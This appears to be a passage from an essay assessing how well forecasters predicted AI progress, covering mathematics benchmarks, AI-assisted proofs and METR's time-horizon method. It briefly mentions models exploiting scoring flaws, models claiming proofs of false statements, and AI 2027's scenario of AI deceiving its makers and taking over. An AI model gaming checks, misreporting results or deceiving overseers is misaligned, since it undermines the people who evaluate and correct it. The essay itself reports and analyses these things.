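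Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a probability of 0.023, and the event happened, so they scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. The table applies the same formula to the other forecasts and shows what each would have scored if no AI had won gold. The tournament and the bet worded the question slightly differently, but both asked about olympiad gold by 2025.

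| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score, since AI won gold | Brier score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Someone guessing 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Everyone named in the table scored worse than a coin toss would have, including Yudkowsky, who won the bet. He also thought the gold medal was unlikely, and beat only people who thought it even less likely. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored better than Yudkowsky by just 0.02.

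One event is very weak evidence of whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was the better forecaster. Something with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so a person who gives accurate 8% forecasts will sometimes look foolish. Christiano measured the evidence in bits. Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, which earned him one bit, enough to move a reader who trusted them equally to odds of two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won, Christiano's 92% against Yudkowsky's 84% would have earned Christiano about an eighth of a bit. Christiano then withdrew his suggestion that readers reweight their trust this way, since neither man had thought carefully about the olympiad.

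Luck in the choice of problems mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the remaining one was far beyond any system. With a different mix of problems, the same models might have won silver or shown a new ability. In 2022, a reader of Christiano's post had similarly noted that a dedicated program might have won gold at the 2015 contest without solving the hardest problem, because five of that year's problems suited machines.

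### Predictions by people who expect trouble

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Most had followed its newsletter or its posts on X, and most were early in their careers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. The organisers wrote up the results with Epoch AI in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

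The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the results, whereas they should have been too high if worried people simply believed the companies' hype. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7%. They expected 62% on Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, and the result was 82%. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real faults in open-source software, and the result was 80.9%. These forecasts covered only one year, about a third as long as those in the 2022 tournament.

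Their forecasts of what AI would do outside tests were less accurate, and erred in both directions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. The higher rating is weak evidence of danger, because OpenAI was assessing its own models.

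Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The latter did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A forecaster could also agree with the others about benchmark scores and still think human-level machines were far off, if they considered benchmarks a poor guide to useful work.

The most detailed warning with a date was *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, so that 100% meant on schedule and 50% meant half speed. It concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 it raised the estimate to about 75%.

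The 65% depends on how the authors combined 15 separate results. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, so the plain average was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred to average within each category first, which gave figures between 58% and 66%, because computing power is easier to predict than what a given amount of it will achieve. This choice was reasonable, and it lowered their own grade.

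Software engineering was the clearest miss. *AI 2027* predicted that the best models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but they reached 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, calls a score of 82% at the end of September "remarkably close". It also credits one August model with 80%, whereas the forecasters gave it 74.5%. When a model has more than one published score, the reviewer's choice of score can affect the grade.

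OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. Its market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted less trouble than occurred. It predicted no incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. The authors accept that xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, may count against their forecast.

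One of the harsher grades arose because the authors revised their view of the past. They had predicted how much AI tools would speed up the software side of AI research. After the scenario came out, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. The authors therefore lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year only reached the level they had originally assigned to its start. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this "arguably" made the grading unfairly harsh. But if the authors misjudged the starting point, the scenario was wrong about how close AI was to automating its own development, which pushes back the later stages.

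The forecasters' results for time horizons, meaning the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated rate of success, depend on whether progress is compared with their forecasting model or with the graph they published, which contained an error. Measured at 80% success, progress on coding tasks matched a typical path from the forecasting model but ran at only 66% of the pace on the graph.

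Judging by the tournament and this grading, AI has progressed faster than cautious forecasters expected in 2022 and slower than the boldest warners expected in 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, the leap to superintelligence that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later once growth in computing power slows. The prediction that AI would deceive its makers and then take over has not come due, and the results for 2025 do not test it.

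Other warners and enthusiasts made forecasts that were more clearly wrong. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* marks two as false. One user predicted that a model would score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%. The other prediction was that a small model would match GPT-4 within six months while learning continuously. Aschenbrenner's record was mixed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), also by a forum contributor, counts three of his main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as unsettled or too early to judge. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade.

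Both deadlines in Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing code have passed, but nobody can give it a Brier score because he stated no probability. Its wording is also loose. If he meant all the world's software, checking the forecast would require a count that nobody publishes, and if he meant only Anthropic's, outsiders would have to rely on the company's own figures. A forecaster who leaves the terms this loose should not get credit for success, even if a narrow reading turns out to be correct.

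*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, revisits forecasts for the year that its author recorded in mid-January. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She decided that this forecast had been proved wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. The result was clearer for her forecast of time horizons, which already looked too low by early March.

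### Reviewing a sceptic

The fullest review of a critic's predictions is Luu's review of Ed Zitron, who claimed that AI products had been stuck in amber. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking it to favour right or wrong ones, then read the posts it linked to. He discarded predictions that he thought ChatGPT had misread and those that no event could disprove. He found Zitron wrong on nearly everything that had come due, often on the claims Zitron had made most confidently.

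Many of those predictions were about companies and do not bear on what AI can do, so Zitron could have been wrong about them and still right that the technology had stopped improving. In a talk in November 2024, he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. He also said that Google's chief executive deserved to be fired for the target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot. Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline.

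In 2024 Zitron argued that models would never make fewer false statements than they already did, and that this capped their performance. Luu thinks both claims were wrong. He points out that developers could already reduce such errors in programming by having a model run its code and try again until the tests passed.

Luu's review is hostile. He compares Zitron to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who kept predicting mass famine, and calls much of what Zitron says nonsense. He also says he wrote the review on four hours' sleep and that it almost certainly contains errors. He corrected one item after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably meant GPT-4.5 where Luu had assumed GPT-5. ChatGPT and Claude found other small mistakes before he published.

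Those admissions make Luu's review more useful, as does one decision in Zitron's favour. A Reddit user had counted Zitron's prediction about OpenAI as a failure because the company did not collapse within two years. Luu found that the original post had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it had raised the money. He left the prediction out because a company that is losing money must do one or the other. Luu also doubts METR's time-horizon measurements and many popular benchmarks, so he has no obvious bias towards claims of rapid progress.

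Even so, the list is not a random sample, so it is not a sound basis for judging critics as a group. To score Marcus's undated warning of diminishing returns, one would first have to decide what it predicted, and his admirers and opponents would disagree about that.

Zitron's case also shows that the choice of predictions can easily distort a score. Suppose a commentator makes 100 predictions, each with 99% confidence. Ninety-nine are trivial, such as that a loss-making company will seek funding, and come true. The other, that AI will stop improving this year, proves false. The trivial predictions score 0.0001 each and the failed one scores 0.9801, so the average is 0.0099, which is almost perfect. An opponent who scored only the failure would report 0.98. The 2022 tournament avoided both distortions because its organisers wrote the questions before anybody knew the answers and scored every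 question that resolved.

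## Tests of mathematics and reasoning on new problems

Test scores rose faster than forecasters expected in 2022, but a critic can reply that the scores are misleading. Many old exam and contest problems are online, often with solutions, so a model may be repeating answers from its training data. Researchers call the presence of test problems in training data contamination. Outsiders can seldom measure it directly because AI companies rarely publish their training data.

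The cleanest way to avoid contamination is to test a model on problems written after its training ended. If the model can only repeat what it has seen, it should score very poorly on these. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 language models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held in 2025. It confirmed that contamination had affected older benchmarks, but also found substantial progress on the new problems. The critics were right that some published scores were inflated, but models could still solve new problems.

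A new contest rules out recall of the answer, but its problems can resemble old ones, so a model may solve them with a familiar method, as students do. Testing whether a model can do more than reuse familiar methods requires unfamiliar kinds of puzzles or questions that nobody has answered yet.

### How a reasoning model learns

Most of the models that do well on such problems are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The developer starts with a language model that already predicts text well and gives it problems whose answers software can check, such as equations or programming exercises. The model writes several attempts at each. The software gives each attempt a reward *r*, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, in proportion to

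(*r* − *b*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)

where *x* is the problem, *y* is the attempt, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gave to writing that attempt, and *b* is the average reward on that problem. The symbol ∇<sub>θ</sub> stands for the direction of change in θ that would make the attempt more likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, so that *b* is 0.25. Training then pushes each right attempt up with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one down with a weight of 0.25. Over a great many problems, this favours habits that tend to end in right answers, such as checking a step or dropping an approach that has failed.

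The developer can also get better answers from the finished model by letting it work longer or running many attempts at once. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024.

Bender and Koller's 2020 argument concerned systems trained only to predict text, whereas a reasoning model has also learned from whether its answers were correct. This training method works best where a machine can mark the answer, which makes mathematics an unusually favourable subject for it.

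### The olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year, and contestants must write full proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system reached the silver-medal standard by solving four of the six. It took two to three days, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, whereas students get nine hours in all. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language for the system.

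A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limits. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its answers and published the proofs so that anyone could check them. OpenAI's arrangement was weaker because the company chose its own graders, but nobody showed that the marks were wrong. Neither company had released the model it used. When the MathArena team gave the same six problems to publicly available models, the best scored under 40%.

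In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores at the maths olympiad. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports the result from Xiaohongshu, the social-media company known in English as RedNote. NDTV reports that Huawei claimed the same result for its own system. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks that year. Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit answers within a time limit without human help, and sent them to the olympiad's organisers for grading. If that is accurate, the grading was more independent than OpenAI's had been in 2025.

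Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, went further, saying on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four leading models and that all four scored 42. His firm has invested in Anthropic, which made one of the models, and a LinkedIn post is poor evidence that the answers were marked carefully.

Contests that the company had no part in marking give better evidence that the skill is real. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, describes entering AI-written solutions in two university-level competitions. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer contest in Hungary agreed to accept one set of solutions without knowing that a language model had written them. The jury of the Putnam competition in the United States graded six sets, knowing that they were AI-written.

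### Three experiments by sceptics

Between October 2024 and June 2025, three papers gave critics their best experimental evidence that language models do not really reason. Each showed a real weakness in the models available at the time.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The new versions required the same reasoning, but most of the roughly 25 models tested did somewhat worse on them. The researchers then added a sentence that had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of those from the last day are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Adding irrelevant sentences like this cut accuracy by up to 65 percentage points in the weakest models and by less than 20 in o1-preview, an early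 version of o1.

The Oxford statistician Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They argued that chance alone could produce many of the drops seen when the numbers were changed, since each test had only 100 questions, and that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. These objections are good against the first experiment but much weaker against the second, where the drops were far too large for chance. The gap between o1-preview and the weaker models already suggested that the distraction problem was shrinking as models improved.

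*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested proof-writing, which earlier evaluations had mostly ignored because final answers are much easier to mark. A model can guess the right number or reach it through an unjustified step. The researchers took the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release and had experts grade full solutions from 11 leading reasoning models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%. All the others scored below 5%, or about two points out of 42, although several did very well on contests that require only a numerical answer.

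The same research group repeated the test on the 2026 contest, and the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 98%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. The marking differed in 2026, when a panel of language models graded the solutions first and the researchers then reviewed every one by hand, because language models are known to be biased judges. More generous marking could not explain a rise from 5% to 98%. The near-total inability to write contest proofs seen in March 2025 had disappeared within about a year.

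*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, caused the biggest stir of the three. The researchers gave models puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The standard models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on the largest. The researchers concluded that extra thinking had only delayed the collapse in accuracy.

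A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, thanked Anthropic's model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing". The reply argues that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. It also argues that the Tower of Hanoi answers had to list every move, although the length of a model's reply is limited, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

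The first point is decisive for the puzzles it covers, but the second is only partly right. A tower of *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At around ten tokens a move (a token is a word or part of one), that list would run to over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could write. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which would have fitted, yet the models' accuracy had already dropped to zero by about that size. So they did lose their place in a long, repetitive procedure, as a person doing it without paper would. The third point, that the same models could write a short program that printed every move, helps explain why this matters less than the paper's title implies.

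Long chains of steps no longer make every AI system fail. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude produced a proof of about 17 million lines, and a checking program found no false step in it. That system had software to reject its mistakes and the models in the Apple experiment did not, so the proof does not show that a model without such software can now carry out a thousand moves without an error.

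Models still often go along with something in a question that they should challenge, as they did in the kiwi problem. The MathArena researchers maintain a test called BrokenArXiv, in which they ask models to prove 87 false statements based on recent research papers. A reliable mathematician would object that the statements are false, but *Beyond Benchmarks* found that leading models in 2026 still frequently claimed to have proved them.

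### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

Epoch AI commissioned the FrontierMath problems from mathematicians and keeps them private. Each has a single answer that a program can check. Tier 4, the hardest part, contains research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the one problem that no AI had managed. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer separated strong models.

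The two scores come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Such errors would have lowered the early scores, but not by enough to explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the two or three that the best model solved in 2025 would have been at most about one in ten of the rest.

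Contamination is harder to rule out here because OpenAI funded the creation of the original FrontierMath problems and could see most of them, which Epoch disclosed only after the benchmark was public. OpenAI said it would not train on the problems, but outsiders cannot verify this, which is a reason to give more weight to tests it was not involved in.

The software engineer François Chollet, who has long doubted that bigger language models would lead to general intelligence, designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to reward learning on the spot and make memorised knowledge useless. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. Language models were very bad at them until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. By then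 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had begun work on a harder second version. By 2026 the first version was nearly solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% at the launch, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for the same model, GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9%.

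The difference came from the harness, the software that feeds a model its observations, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

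The right figure for comparing models is 62.7%, which is already a steep rise from 0.5% in six months. The higher score matters for the argument about danger, because nobody who uses an AI system, for good or ill, has to use a neutral harness. A critic who studies a bare model may describe it correctly and still underestimate what people can build around it. The results are compatible with both OpenAI's announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and the foundation's statement that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

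### Problems that nobody had solved

No model can have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem. Until 2026 AI had contributed little to solving such problems. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Larger announcements followed, and outsiders have checked them to very different degrees.

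The checking relies heavily on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that software can verify each step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that the software checks the code against whatever statement its author has put at the start. A person must still make sure that this statement expresses the problem the publisher claims to have solved.

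OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents what the company described as a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof, by an unreleased OpenAI system, concludes that it can. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians it spoke to believed the proof was correct but found the 166-page manuscript almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans".

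Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean version does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean code verifies the theorem but not the paper's argument for it.

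On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only errors found in the first day.

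OpenAI disclosed how often the model failed, which companies seldom do. It had set the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on fewer than one in ten, and some of that progress was partial. This is a remarkable rate for open research questions, but a reader who sees only the successes would badly overestimate the model's chance of making progress on any given problem.

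OpenAI then announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's work on two of them, the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science, for specialists to examine. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private and asked five outside physicists to assess it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, after checking that about a million lines of Lean matched the official problem. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open, and the physicist Edward Witten guessed that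 a solution is "pretty far off".

The most famous result came from Anthropic. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros govern how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. It states that all the zeros, apart from some that mathematicians consider trivial, lie on a single line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Two outside specialists examined the work. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis.

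On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. They used several checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an invalid argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the volunteers also used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib had already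 defined it, not an easier statement.

The table lists the main announcements since August and the state of the checks in late November 2026.

| Result | Company | Checks by outsiders | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Riemann zeros on the line, August | Anthropic | Two specialists examined the paper | Nothing major |
| Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI | Mathematicians believe it correct; Hansen's team compared the paper with the code | A paper that matches the code |
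| 722 manuscripts, October | OpenAI | Piecemeal | Full verification of about half the results |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | OpenAI | Specialists have the output | A verdict |
| Yang–Mills existence, October | OpenAI | Five physicists whom OpenAI convened | Release of the written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Anthropic | Lean and Mathlib communities; Sutherland | A readable explanation |

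The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. This doesn't show whether the proof is right, because the institute considers a prize only after publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Borrowed ideas and large bills

Contamination takes a different form when a problem is new but the ideas used to solve it may not be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Learning that a hard problem is within reach is a useful hint. Mathematicians working on closely related questions had also spent months using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, some of them with unpublished drafts. OpenAI said that its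 staff and agents had not seen the researchers' private data, but at first it also said that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of Codex had helped to improve its models.

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the model was trained on the private drafts, but only OpenAI holds the records that could settle the question. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The result is therefore stronger evidence that AI can finish a difficult research programme than that it can start one.

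Claude also had human help on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, which he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he has not yet mastered. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in Mint's *Claude solves mathematical problem that remained unsolved for 160 years*. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians were still working through in late November. If it holds up, humans were able to prove the hypothesis without AI at about the same time, but Claude's contribution would be no less real.

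The computing power behind these results varies enormously. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and they wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Mint reports a bill of $15 million. The average result in the October release took computing power equivalent to about three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer subscription, according to Fakti.bg. A critic can fairly say that the most spectacular results show what a rich company can do with a problem it picks, and that an ordinary user should not expect the same. But the high cost is not evidence that the ability does not exist, and it is a poor guide to who will have the ability in a few years. The ARC puzzles went from needing enormous computing power to costing about 50 cents each in little over a year.

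### Answers that a machine can mark

By late 2026 these results had refuted the view that language models were close to a ceiling in formal reasoning. Marcus was wrong to suggest in 2022 that the gains from scaling were already faltering in reasoning, although simple scaling deserves only part of the credit for the progress since then. Developers also changed how they trained the models, and the strongest results relied on Lean. Their use of Lean gives some support to Marcus's proposal to combine neural networks with explicit, rule-based software.

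People who follow the subject closely were also surprised. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He was partly right, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a scenario where an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to solve the problem. But in that scenario the damage came from how the AI pursued its goal. Claude produced the proof in about six weeks, at a mathematician's request, without causing any such damage. We can't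 tell from a correct proof what a system would do with more freedom, or whether it would hide its intentions.

How far the skill carries over to other work is also uncertain. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is plausible because performance depends partly on whether a program can check the answers. Developers can use such a program to train a model on millions of problems, and the same kind of program can discard the model's mistakes when it is in use. A system that is wrong nine times out of ten is still very useful if a reliable check picks out the correct answer. Most office work, medicine and politics lack a quick and certain test of success. Where no such check exists, errors reach the user, as the false proofs in BrokenArXiv show.

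Coding and hacking are closer to mathematics, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and an attacker either gets into a system or does not. AI can therefore be trained on both with automatic marking. People who warn about AI fear its progress in both areas.

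## Coding agents and the length of tasks they complete

Researchers began testing language models on real programming early, because a computer can mark the result. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues collected 2,294 problems that people had reported in 12 popular open-source Python projects. The model received the project's code and the text of the report, and had to change the code so that it passed hidden tests from the developers' own fix. The best model solved 1.96% of the problems. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 of these problems that software developers had reviewed for clear wording and fair tests. The best score on that set was 80.9% at the end of 2025, and newer models have come close to the maximum.

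In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the reviewed set and said the set had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

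Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, a programmer who solved all 500 correctly without having seen the answers might score only about 84%. This ceiling is approximate because a faulty test can still accept some correct solutions. Above it, though, a model increasingly has to write the particular solution the test was written for, which it can do by remembering the original fix. The last points gained on SWE-bench Verified are therefore the weakest evidence of skill. The ceiling also means that the missed target in *AI 2027*, 85% by mid-2025, counts less against the forecast, since a solver who hadn't seen the answers could barely have reached it.

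The faulty tests were in the set all along, so they cannot explain the earlier rise. Contamination may explain some of it, though nobody outside the companies can say how much. The 1.96% also came from the full set, which was harder than the reviewed set because it included unclear problems that the reviewers removed. The models improved a great deal, but the scores don't show how much.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that a benchmark score can rank two models without showing how much better one is, since a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Even sound benchmarks have this problem to some degree. METR has tried to get around it by measuring ability in hours of human work.

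### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

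To measure how long tasks are, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The original suite had 170 tasks, and the version introduced in January 2026 has 228. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them.

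METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it on every task six times. The original method used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and change the score where necessary.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so that going from one hour to two counts the same as going from four hours to eight. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

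*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)<sup>β</sup>)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are then (*T*/*t*)<sup>β</sup>.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, shows how this works. On the original suite its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Both lie on the same curve, so together they fix β. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, which gives

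4 = (289/27)<sup>β</sup> = 10.7<sup>β</sup>, so β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585

Each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.5, because 2<sup>0.585</sup> = 1.5. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, the odds are (289/480)<sup>0.585</sup> = 0.74, so the predicted chance of success is 0.74/1.74, or about 43%.

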